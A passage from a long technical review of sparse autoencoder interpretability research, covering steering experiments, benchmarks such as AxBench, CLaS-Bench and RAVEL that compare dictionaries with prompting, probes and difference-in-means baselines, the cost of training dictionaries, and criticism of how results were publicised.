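Templeton and colleagues took seven latents that had steered the model successfully and could be found with just one or two positive and negative examples. For each latent, they computed a difference in means from the same examples, using the activation at the last token of each text. They then added multiples of this vector to the model's activations, adjusting the strength by hand until the output changed but still made sense. In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the vector steered about as well as the latent. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the latent worked. They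 also looked at the texts that most activated each difference-in-means vector, but could not interpret any of the vectors.

The baseline had little chance under these conditions. The latent had already succeeded in all seven cases, and the researchers judged the outputs by eye. The number of examples matters even more. Suppose a concept shifts the average activation by $\delta$, and the activations of individual texts vary around their average with covariance $\Sigma$. With $n$ independent examples on each side, the difference in means equals $\delta$ plus noise with covariance $2\Sigma/n$. With one example on each side, the vector also includes every other difference between the two texts. Increasing $n$ from 1 to 72, the number in the later benchmark, reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of about 8.5.

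Both methods used the same examples, but the dictionary had an advantage because the examples were needed only to choose among directions it had already learned, while the difference in means had to be computed from the examples alone. This helps someone who has two examples and can't get more, but few people are in that position when a language model can write a hundred in minutes. The team also noted that more examples would be available in most applications, and that other methods might then do as well or better. They left a rigorous comparison to future work.

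"Scaling Monosemanticity" also acknowledged that it did not show that any latent was useful for safety. The researchers had no true objective for judging a dictionary, since the training loss was only a proxy for interpretability. They also thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than training Sonnet.

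*Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, relays the team's three reasons for preferring dictionaries to probes: a developer has to train a dictionary only once per model, each later search is fast and takes little compute, and a search can find something nobody expected. The first two reasons concern compute, so their strength depends on how many concepts a user wants to find. The third repeats the argument from discovery.

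### The publicity

These caveats got less attention than the bridge demonstration. On the day the paper came out, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published a critical review, *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024). He called the experiments brilliant but complained that Anthropic and its employees promoted every interpretability paper in the same way, as groundbreaking progress with some work left to do, and he pointed to company posts from that day and from October 2023. The *New York Times* also ran an article that day, which Casper suspected Anthropic had arranged, though he granted that it covered the limitations helpfully. He added that Anthropic's papers don't go through peer review, which might have caught overstatements. He was beginning to wonder whether the team's agenda was "safety washing", meaning research that makes a company look careful without making its products safer.

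Casper's most serious charge concerned claims made to governments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told both the UK Parliament and President Biden that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of understanding how AI models work. Well-known technologists, including Yann LeCun and John Carmack, signed the letter to Biden. According to a commenter on Casper's review, Carmack later said he had not proofread it, and he and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, admitted that the claim was false.

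*Scaling Monosemanticity* cannot have caused this, because the firm posted the letter to Biden in November 2023, six months before the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. Bricken and colleagues' paper had come out a month before the letter. If Anthropic's publicity contributed, it was the publicity for that paper, which studied a one-layer model.

Several commenters defended Anthropic, noting that Chris Olah, who helped lead the research, had told the *New York Times* that much remained to be done, and that the paper discusses the researchers' inability to evaluate dictionaries. One blamed only the investors and called the letter a lie. Casper agreed that these points were basically fair. But he thought that claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", the first item in the paper's list of key results, had helped create the misconception. He also thought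 it was reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively.

The investors misrepresented the science, and careful wording can't reliably prevent that. But when the claim that the problem was solved reached two governments, the only published test of a dictionary against a simple method that uses labelled data was one narrow experiment on erasure.

### Ten predictions made in advance

Casper had put his expectations on record on 5 May 2024, sixteen days before the paper appeared. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a page on a prediction market, reproduces his ten predictions:

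| Prediction for Anthropic's next paper | Probability | Rival method named | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inspect what activates latents and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | None | Yes |
| Researchers turn hand-picked latents up or down | 95% | None | Yes |
| A hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | None | Yes |
| Fine-tuning the model through its latents | 20% | LoRA | No |
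| Running the model through a dictionary removes unforeseen harmful abilities | 20% | Dense autoencoder, distillation | No |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behavior present in the dictionary's training data | 25% | Data screening | No |
| Finding and fixing a new bug absent from that data | 5% | None | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs from high reconstruction error | 15% | Non-sparse autoencoder | No |
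| Adversarial training that perturbs the latents | 10% | None | No |
| Edits chosen without first looking at which latents exist | 5% | Model editing, fine-tuning | No |

The first three are demonstrations that had all appeared in earlier papers. Five of the other seven name a method that the dictionary would have to match or beat. Casper wrote at the time that the demonstrations could not show that dictionaries were competitive with other techniques, and that he thought the paper was less likely to show this than to include the demonstrations.

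He then scored the paper by giving it $1-p$ points for each thing it did and $-p$ for each thing it did not do, where $p$ was his probability. The first three items add $0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26$ and the other seven subtract 1.00, for a total of $-0.74$. Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations, which it did, but only slightly. His probabilities add up to 3.74, so he expected between three and four of the ten, and the paper did three. If the events were independent, his probabilities imply about a one in three chance that none of the last seven would happen.

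The list is also demanding for an interpretability paper. Casper himself said that two of the items, fine-tuning through latents and removing unforeseen abilities, would not count as interpretability. The exercise does show that the gap was predictable. An outsider could tell from the published record, two weeks ahead, that the paper would contain striking examples and would probably not beat other methods. The market on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten by late May 2025, on a model about as good as Sonnet, resolved to "no".

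In the comments on the review, one reader asked whether steering already counted as a practical task. Casper replied that it fell short because the team had chosen its edits after seeing which latents were available, whereas a proper test would start from a fixed list of edits. He added that the team had not compared the edits with existing ways of changing a model's behavior. He admitted that a fair comparison was difficult because a dictionary takes so many resources to build before its first use, but he thought a baseline was still needed. Another commenter made a similar criticism and suggested, as an easy test, turning down the sycophancy latent to see whether the model did better on a sycophancy benchmark.

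The best defense of Anthropic came from a reader who argued that independent researchers could run many of the missing experiments but not the scaling experiment, because only a laboratory has a production model and the computing power to train dictionaries on it. It was worth finding out whether the method scaled, since it might not have. This is a good reason for doing the scaling experiment first, but a weaker reason for leaving out the baseline. Outsiders had no access to Sonnet's activations, so only Anthropic could test those 34 million latents against a difference in means from a hundred examples. That test would have needed almost no computing power compared with training the dictionaries.

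### AxBench

The systematic comparison, AxBench, came in January 2025 from Wu and colleagues, who were outside the large laboratories' interpretability teams. AxBench tested two layers in each of two open Google models, the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind had released in August 2024.

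The 500 concepts in the main test come from the dictionaries. Wu and colleagues sampled them from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, which has a short description of each latent written by a language model. For every concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training texts that contain the concept and 72 that do not. Some of the negative texts for the detection test are deliberately hard because they use a word related to the concept, but in another sense.

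This choice of concepts affects the dictionary's score in two ways. Every concept has a latent that is supposed to represent it, so the dictionary never fails because it lacks a latent, as it might if the concept were a particular London borough. But if a latent's description is wrong, the latent steers the model toward something else and scores badly, even if it would be excellent for steering toward that other thing.

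For the steering test, each method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}},$$

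which also runs from 0 to 2 and counts as zero if any part is zero. Grades of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. A model that is asked for a cake recipe and only declares that it is the Golden Gate Bridge would get 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, and so 0 overall. By this measure much of what made Golden Gate Claude entertaining counts as failure.

The averages over both models and all four layers were as follows. A dash marks a combination without a score.

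| Method | Uses the labelled examples | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Yes | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only) | Yes | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, existing descriptions | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labels | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
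| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | – |

LoReFT trains a small edit to the model's activations without changing its weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, is a version of LoReFT that learns one direction per concept and uses it for both detection and steering.

Prompting easily scored highest on the steering test, and its lead grew with model size, which makes sense because larger models are usually better at following instructions. It averaged about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger, while dictionaries stayed at about 0.16 on both. On detection, a dictionary with existing descriptions scored far below even a classifier that only counts words.

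Prompting steered much better than the dictionary, but the difference in means was only modestly better. The difference in means also had a poor average score, 0.239, and its concept-by-concept win rate against the dictionary was only 58.7% in the table of results, or 61.6% in the accompanying text. The linear probe steered worse than the dictionary, although it was almost the best detector in the test, so not every simple baseline beat the dictionary at steering. As the MATS group had found in 2023, a direction can separate two sets of texts very well without being effective for steering.

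Using labels to choose the latent that best detected each concept closed most of the gap in detection, so many of the latents' descriptions must have been poor guides to what activates them. The same change slightly lowered the steering score.

Some caution is warranted because language models wrote the data and graded the answers, and Wu and colleagues included their own method in the comparison. The last point does not affect the ranking of prompting and dictionaries, where the gap was more than fivefold.

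### How long the comparison took

The lag for steering was eight months counted from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, or fifteen months counted from the autumn of 2023, when both early papers mentioned control of a model's behavior. Researchers could have tested either claim at the time against prompting or a newer baseline, simple activation vectors. Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) recount in *CLaS-Bench* that other researchers had used such vectors to make models more truthful or less sycophantic by the end of 2023.

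It is fairer to count outsiders' delay from August 2024, when Gemma Scope gave them the first large public collection of dictionaries for a capable chat model. AxBench appeared five months later, which is quick for a benchmark of its size. It cites several earlier evaluations, most from 2024, in which dictionaries and other steering methods gained control of the output but weakened the model's general abilities. Esin Durmus, who led one of these evaluations, also contributed to *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

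In one sense there was no lag between Anthropic's claim and a baseline test, because an appendix published with the claim included one. The team built the right baseline and found that it matched the latent in two cases out of seven. It took eight months for a test to appear with enough examples, concepts chosen without regard to whether steering had already worked, and a score that others could reproduce.

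### The same contest in 32 languages

A year after AxBench, Gurgurov and colleagues tested how well steering can make a model answer in a chosen language, whatever the language of the question. Their benchmark, *CLaS-Bench*, has 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is again a harmonic mean, this time of the share of answers in the right language and a rating of their relevance.

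On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the difference in means averaged 84.5 and the dictionary 42.3. The difference in means beat the dictionary in all 32 languages. Steering with neurons that an automatic filter had identified as language-specific averaged 80.1, and steering with a probe's direction averaged 48.6. Prompting came third this time, with 67.7 for instructions in English and 67.3 for instructions in the target language. It did especially badly when the target was English, because the model tended to answer in the language of the question despite being told otherwise. Prompting still worked better than the difference in means for six languages, including Tibetan, Georgian and Swahili, where the difference in means did poorly.

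The dictionary method here used labels too. The researchers averaged the latents' activity over 10 million tokens per language, took the difference between target and source, and decoded it back into an activation. With the reconstruction error added back, this once more comes down to adding a fixed vector:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, D\,\frac{\Delta_f}{\lVert \Delta_f \rVert},$$

where $\Delta_f$ is the difference in latent activity, the columns of $D$ are the latents' directions and $\alpha$ is the strength. So this is a contest between two differences in means, one taken directly and one that has to pass through the dictionary. On this task the detour was harmful.

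It is less clear how much of the 42-point gap the dictionary caused. Ready-made dictionaries existed for only five of the model's layers, whereas the direct method could use any layer. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the best settings used layer 20 for the direct method and layer 25 for the dictionary, so the comparison does not isolate the dictionary's effect. Gurgurov and colleagues themselves suspect that the dictionaries' training data included little text in some languages, which is consistent with results ranging from 85.4 for Chinese to about 6 for Tibetan, Georgian, Maltese and Swahili. For users, these are still limitations of the method, because they usually have to use the dictionaries that already exist.

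### The reply of 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in May 2026 that AxBench had tested dictionaries with bad labels. They replaced descriptions by a language model with tags that people had put on their own posts in eleven forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The forums included cooking, law and sports.

For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored each pairing of latent and tag with an adjusted F1 score, which is higher when the latent is active on most posts with the tag and few without it. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped latents with little apparent influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs. Finally, they steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents and scored the answers using AxBench's method.

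On several forums the latents did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, and much better than dictionaries had done there, but prompting still did better. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions, they got roughly the low scores that Wu and colleagues had reported, so the improvement does not come from a different test set-up. They also incorrectly describe AxBench as differing from their study by using one steering strength for all latents. Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept.

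The dictionary's training is still unsupervised, but the method as a whole needs thousands of posts that people have tagged. AxBench fixed its concepts first and then tested how well each method steered toward them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen chose which concepts to test based on the dictionary's best matches. Their result therefore shows that some latents steer well and can be found with labelled data, but not how often a user who wants a given concept will find such a latent.

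Two other findings suggest that this selection explains much of the gain. In AxBench, better labels for a fixed list of concepts did not improve steering. In the 2026 experiments, the selected latents steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia descriptions, so better wording cannot fully explain the gain.

The comparison with LoRA also mixes two sets of concepts. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, many of which are awkward descriptions of latents, while the new dictionary scores come from simple tags such as "baseball". Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to the simpler labels, and LoRA might have as well, but they did not rerun it. They also did not test the difference in means, although the tagged posts would have supplied the examples it needs.

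Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend steering with latents for products. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model, and think prompting will be hard to match because developers train models to follow prompts. They think steering is useful in research, where a successful edit confirms that a latent does what its label describes. Templeton and colleagues had used the bridge latent in a similar way two years earlier.

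## Dictionaries for GPT-4 and Gemma 2, and the cost of training them

On 6 June 2024, about two weeks after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, OpenAI announced a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Google DeepMind followed on 31 July with Gemma Scope, the free collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models that AxBench later used. Both projects took a great deal of computing power and engineering, which is one possible reason comparisons with simple baselines came late.

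### The two training runs

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the GPT-4 run. The team trained the dictionary on 40 billion tokens, using activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Large dictionaries tend to waste capacity on dead latents, which are latents that never activate over 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in the team's experiments. Better initialization of the encoder and an extra training term that brings dead latents back into use cut this to 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary. That left about 15 million live latents, compared with 12 million in Anthropic's nominally larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

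The team had to split the dictionary into 512 parts to train it, and lacked the compute to train until the error stopped falling. The compute needed also grows faster than the dictionary. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the error to stop falling grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Compute is proportional to latents times tokens, so it grows as $n^{1.65}$. On this trend, a dictionary a thousand times larger would take about 90,000 times the compute. OpenAI's public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), suggested that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of latents.

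DeepMind instead trained many smaller dictionaries. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400, covering every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion one. The total is over 2,000 if versions with different sparsity are counted separately. Each dictionary has between 16,384 and about a million latents and was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

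Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, because storing them was much cheaper than running the language model again for each new dictionary. Its announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), compares this to a million copies of English Wikipedia and reports that training the dictionaries took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of the compute used for GPT-3.

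### A probe and a dictionary side by side

In the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, an activation has 3,584 numbers. A linear probe needs one weight for each of them and an offset, so it has 3,585 parameters. A dictionary with 131,072 latents needs an encoder weight and a decoder weight for every pairing of a latent with one of the 3,584 numbers:

$$2 \times 131{,}072 \times 3{,}584 \approx 940 \text{ million}.$$

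The offsets and thresholds add very few parameters, so the dictionary has about 262,000 times as many as the probe. The gap in training data is even wider. The table is based on a probe trained on 144 labelled texts, as in AxBench, with one stored activation per text.

| | Linear probe | Dictionary with 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3,585 | about 940 million |
| Training data | 144 labelled texts | 8 billion tokens without labels |
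| Stored activations | about 2 megabytes | about 100 tebibytes |
| Training time | seconds on a laptop | about a day on eight TPUv3 chips |
| Result | one direction for a chosen concept | 131,072 directions without labels |

Lieberum and colleagues report a training speed of 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 processors. At that speed, training the dictionary on eight billion tokens, or about 1.95 million batches, takes 24 hours.

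The table is a little unfair to the dictionary, which supplies 131,072 directions at once. The same number of probes would have 470 million parameters, half as many as the dictionary, and someone would have to label data for each probe. The dictionary's day of training comes to about five seconds of one chip's time per latent. This supports the argument Anthropic's team had made for dictionaries, that they can be trained once and then searched with little extra work, but only for someone who will use thousands of the directions.

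### A better curve without a more useful dictionary

Researchers compared dictionaries mainly by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, measured as L0, the average number of active latents. They trained each design at several settings, and each setting gave one point on that design's curve. They judged a design better if it had less error at the same L0.

Error can mean the squared reconstruction error, or the harm to the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation. One way to score that harm is loss recovered, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define as

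$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{rebuilt}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}} .$$

Each $L$ is the model's average error in predicting the next token when it uses the reconstruction, the original activation, or an activation of all zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%.

Loss recovered can make a dictionary look better than it is. Setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions, so the denominator is very large. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with zeros and 2.18 with the reconstruction. The score is then $1 - 0.18/10 = 98.2\%$, although a rise of 0.18 makes a language model substantially worse. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues preferred to compare models by training compute, and found that GPT-4 running on the reconstructions was only as good as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

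Between April and July 2024, three new designs improved the curve. All three deal with the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes by separating whether a latent is active from how strongly it activates.

| Design | Date | How it chooses active latents | Result on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | April 2024 | A separate gate decides, and only the gate pays the penalty | About half as many active latents as the standard design at comparable accuracy |
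| TopK | June 2024 | The $k$ largest values survive, with no penalty | Better than the standard design, comparable to Gated |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | A value survives unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold | Better than Gated, equal to or slightly better than TopK |

The small invented dictionary from the first section shows how such a change can improve the curve without making the dictionary more useful. For the activation $(2,\ 0.8)$, the standard encoder subtracted 0.5 from the first latent's value of 2, and the decoder returned $(1.5,\ 0)$ with a squared error of 0.89. A JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the 2 and still sets the other two latents to zero. The reconstruction becomes $(2,\ 0)$, and the error falls 28% to 0.64 with the same single active latent. But the activation $(2,\ -0.8)$ still produces the same code, so the dictionary is no better at telling questions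 from statements.

Gao and colleagues noted in a footnote that a dictionary of unlimited size could have one latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, the best possible score on both reconstruction and sparsity, but researchers would learn nothing from it about the model's structure.

The designers checked whether the new latents were harder to interpret. In the Gated study, human raters found them about as interpretable as the old ones, and the study could not establish which were better. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) likewise found JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents similarly interpretable. The better curves therefore came with no obvious loss of interpretability, but these checks don't show a gain, and Kantamneni and colleagues later found no statistically significant gain in classification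 either.

In these papers, "baseline" usually meant an older dictionary. The Gated paper calls the standard design "the baseline SAE". Because a Gated dictionary can need up to 50% more compute to train, the paper gave the standard one 50% more latents. This made the comparison a fair test of which dictionary to train, but it didn't test whether to train one at all.

Researchers knew that the curve was only a proxy. Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates* described changes to its training method aimed at lowering the training loss, and acknowledged that loss was not the ultimate objective. The team was generally excited by any change that consistently cut the loss by at least 1%. It also warned that L0 could be unstable. In some cases, training half as many latents for twice as long changed the reconstruction error by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that there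 was no consensus on a reliable measure of quality, and the benchmark suite SAEBench later tried to provide one.

### What OpenAI measured besides the curve

Gao and colleagues went further than most by using three measures besides the harm to the model's predictions. With two of these, they tested whether simple text patterns could predict when a latent is active and measured how many of the model's possible next tokens change when a latent is removed. The effects of latents were fairly concentrated, scoring 10–14%, compared with 60% for the individual entries of the residual stream, called channels.

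The third came close to a test against a linear probe. The team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, including the sentiment of product reviews, the language of a text, the topic of a news story and whether a comment is toxic. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to one latent at a time and kept the latent with the lowest prediction loss. As a baseline, they did the same with single channels. On GPT-4, the dictionaries did better than the channels, which had an average loss of 0.600. Always answering "50%" gives a loss of 0.693.

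But a linear probe uses all the channels at once, and the paper reports no such probe. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 has the same single-channel baseline. A full probe could not have done worse than a single latent on the data used for fitting because, as with the 2023 dictionaries, a classifier built on one latent is already a linear probe with a fixed direction. It was still unclear how large the gap was and whether it held on new examples.

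The single-channel baseline was also weak because there are far fewer channels than the dictionary's 16 million latents, so the best latent will look better partly by luck. Luck can't be the whole explanation, since the score improved during training while the number of latents stayed the same. Still, an equally large set of random directions would have been a fairer baseline.

Which dictionary was best also depended on the measure. Allowing more active latents made them harder to explain with text patterns but, up to a point, improved the classification score. A team that wanted the most useful dictionary therefore had to decide what to use it for. Gao and colleagues wrote that much more work was needed to find out which measures track practical applications, and to study those applications. In its announcement, OpenAI said it hoped the latents would help with monitoring and steering, and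 that it planned to test this on its leading models.

### How far cost explains the delay

Training dictionaries took time that researchers could have spent testing them, and because the field was so small, it probably displaced other experiments too. In its April 2024 update, Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide, and its own team had 17 people. In an update around the same time, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling dictionaries to larger models and doing more basic science on them. For Gemma Scope, engineers had to build a system of shared servers, because training a single dictionary on Gemma 2 9B at full speed meant reading more than a gibibyte of activations per second.

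The cost of training could also be used to excuse bad results. Anthropic wrote that its 2023 method often produced many dead or nearly identical latents in large dictionaries. If a dictionary from that period had lost to a probe, its defenders could reasonably have blamed the training. This is an inference about incentives, not a documented case of someone dismissing a test. If a complete dictionary needs billions of latents, the same excuse would be available for any smaller one. An early comparison would have been useful even with a poor dictionary, because the probe's score would have given later designs a fixed target and shown researchers whether two years of better curves were closing the gap.

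Once these expensive tools existed, other researchers had good reason to build on them. Gemma Scope came with a tutorial and an interactive demonstration, and Lieberum and colleagues hoped it would support more ambitious safety research. Google DeepMind continued to invest in such tools after its critical reassessment in March 2025. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) appeared that December and, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

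But the same releases made independent tests possible. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the cost of training had limited research outside industry, and contrasted it with the cost of probes and steering vectors. Their list of open problems includes using dictionaries on real-world tasks "compared to fair baselines", and specifically suggests comparing latents with steering vectors. AxBench later made that comparison. OpenAI released its code and its dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, but for GPT-4 it offered only a tool for viewing latents. Outsiders could therefore run the missing probe comparison on GPT-2 small but not on GPT-4.

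Cost is a good explanation for why outsiders did not test dictionaries on large models before the summer of 2024, but a weak one for the laboratories, which had already trained the dictionaries and had the activations. DeepMind's update from early 2024 even includes a small comparison between steering vectors built from latents and ordinary ones, with better results in some cases and difficulties in others. OpenAI's team already had 61 labelled datasets and code for logistic regression, so a full probe would have added almost nothing to the cost.

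## The comparisons sparse autoencoders lost in 2024, and what peer reviewers asked for

OpenAI's team left out a full linear probe, but other researchers were already running such comparisons. Between February and October 2024, five studies tested dictionaries against methods that learn from labels or examples. The dictionaries lost in all five, though not on every measure. Researchers did try baselines during the boom, then, and the first of these studies appeared only four months after Bricken and colleagues' paper. It is harder to explain why the results made so little difference.

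### Changing one fact about a city

When a language model processes "Paris", it encodes the city's country, continent, language and other facts in one list of numbers. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether interpretability methods can find the part of that list that encodes only one of these facts.

Their test swaps values between two runs of the model. A researcher first runs it on a sentence about Tokyo and records the units that a method has picked out as carrying the continent. The researcher then runs it on "Paris is in the continent of" and overwrites the same units with the Tokyo values. If the method chose well, the model now answers "Asia". The same swap should leave "People in Paris speak" alone, so that the model still answers "French". The score is the average of two success rates:

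$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}),$$

where Cause is how often the target fact changes as intended and Iso is how often the other facts stay as they were.

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Huang and colleagues ran it on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, and trained their own dictionary of 16,384 latents. They used a linear classifier and the labels to choose the latents for each fact. The table gives percentage scores for entities and for prompt wordings that the methods had not seen in training.

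| Method | Training signal | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | None | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | None | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | Swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Mask over neurons, multi-task | Swaps | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
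| DAS, multi-task | Swaps | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The adversarial probe looks for the directions whose removal most reduces a classifier's ability to predict the fact. The mask learns which neurons to swap, while DAS learns new directions to swap. Both learn from examples of what the model should answer after a swap, and their multi-task versions also learn to keep the other facts unchanged.

The dictionary did much better than PCA. It tied with the probe on new entities and scored four points lower on new wordings. It also lost to the neurons, which is more awkward because researchers had built dictionaries to replace neurons. But the mask was trained on the same kind of swap that the test uses, and the latents were not, so the gap may come from how the units were chosen rather than from the units themselves.

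An edit that changes nothing would score about 50, because Cause would be near 0 and Iso near 100. The dictionary and the probe therefore scored no better overall than leaving the model alone, although they may have reached that score by changing many facts, including the wrong ones. The dictionary is also at a disadvantage because the edited activation has to pass back through the decoder, where any reconstruction error can damage the answer, as Huang and colleagues mention. They concluded that unsupervised methods struggle, which fitted earlier evidence that such separation is hard to learn without supervision.

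In September 2024 Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote RAVEL, returned to the question in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024). The paper removed the unequal selection by training the same kind of mask over neurons and over latents. It used four dictionaries that other people had trained and released, so a poor result could not be blamed on Chaudhary and Geiger rushing their own training. The task was to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. These are the scores for changing the country, at two layers; those for changing the continent were within five points.

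| Units swapped | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's TopK dictionary | 73 | 70 |
| Joseph Bloom's standard dictionary | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo Research's two dictionaries | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |

Only OpenAI's dictionary performed about as well as the neurons, and it failed in the same way. At layer 1, its "country" latents changed the country 95% of the time but left the continent unchanged only 51% of the time. DAS changed the country and preserved the continent in well over 90% of cases, so GPT-2 keeps the two facts in separable directions that the dictionaries did not find. Changing the country GPT-2 assigns to Toronto from Canada to Japan therefore doesn't have to change the continent to Asia.

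Some of the low scores come from poor reconstruction. At layer 1, GPT-2 still got only about half of the facts about these cities right when it ran on the Bloom dictionary's output, and almost none with one of the Apollo dictionaries. The study was also small, because GPT-2 gets so few geography facts right that only 40 cities were usable. That left 320 test swaps for each of the two facts, so differences of two or three points between OpenAI's dictionary and the neurons mean little. Chaudhary and Geiger claimed only that one dictionary had reached the neuron baseline and that none had come near DAS. They also said that researchers had put more into scaling dictionaries than into evaluating them.

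### Swapping a name with averages

DAS has to run the model many times to learn its directions, so it is not a simple baseline. A method that needs much less computation had already beaten dictionaries in May 2024, the month of the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used the task from Cunningham and colleagues' editing test, in which the model must finish a sentence with the name that appears only once. The paper described each sentence by three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

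They then built a supervised dictionary by averaging. For each value $v$ of an attribute, such as the name "Mary", its direction is

$$u_v = \bar{a}_v - \bar{a},$$

the average activation over sentences with that value minus the average over all sentences. To change "Mary" to "Anna", they subtract one direction and add the other. The overall average cancels:

$$a' = a - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Anna}} = a + \big(\bar{a}_{\text{Anna}} - \bar{a}_{\text{Mary}}\big).$$

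The edit is a difference in means. So a published test of dictionaries against this baseline existed eight months before AxBench, although it covered only one task in GPT-2 small.

Makelov and colleagues judged each edit by comparing the model's answer with the answer it gave when they copied in activations from a sentence that contained the new value. Supervised edits agreed with this reference more than 80% of the time. Sparse autoencoders trained only on sentences from the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that appears once, but they needed more changes per edit. Sparse autoencoders trained on general web text, as is usual, often needed 32 or more changes to have a clear effect. Some of these edits replaced almost the whole reconstruction, so they provide little evidence about whether the dictionary has separated the attributes.

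Makelov and colleagues also included a null baseline. They trained autoencoders on the task sentences but kept the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values. These autoencoders controlled the model much less well than ordinary task-trained ones, but about as well as the usual kind of dictionary, trained on web text. This result is damaging for web-text dictionaries, although they had not trained on the task's own sentences as the random-direction autoencoders had.

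The study also had positive results. Many latents had a clear meaning in terms of the names and their order, and keeping only the interpretable latents often preserved much of the model's performance. The researchers warned that they had not tuned their autoencoders thoroughly and that tuned ones might perform much better.

One of their observations helps explain how a dictionary can miss something that a simple average finds. In one part of the model, both names affected the answer, but the signal for one was somewhat stronger. Across a wide range of training settings, the autoencoders learned latents for individual names in the stronger signal but few for those in the weaker one. Makelov and colleagues called this occlusion and reproduced it in toy models. Unlike averaging over labelled sentences, training an autoencoder favors strong signals because capturing them improves reconstruction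 more, however much a weak signal matters to the answer.

### Reading a game board

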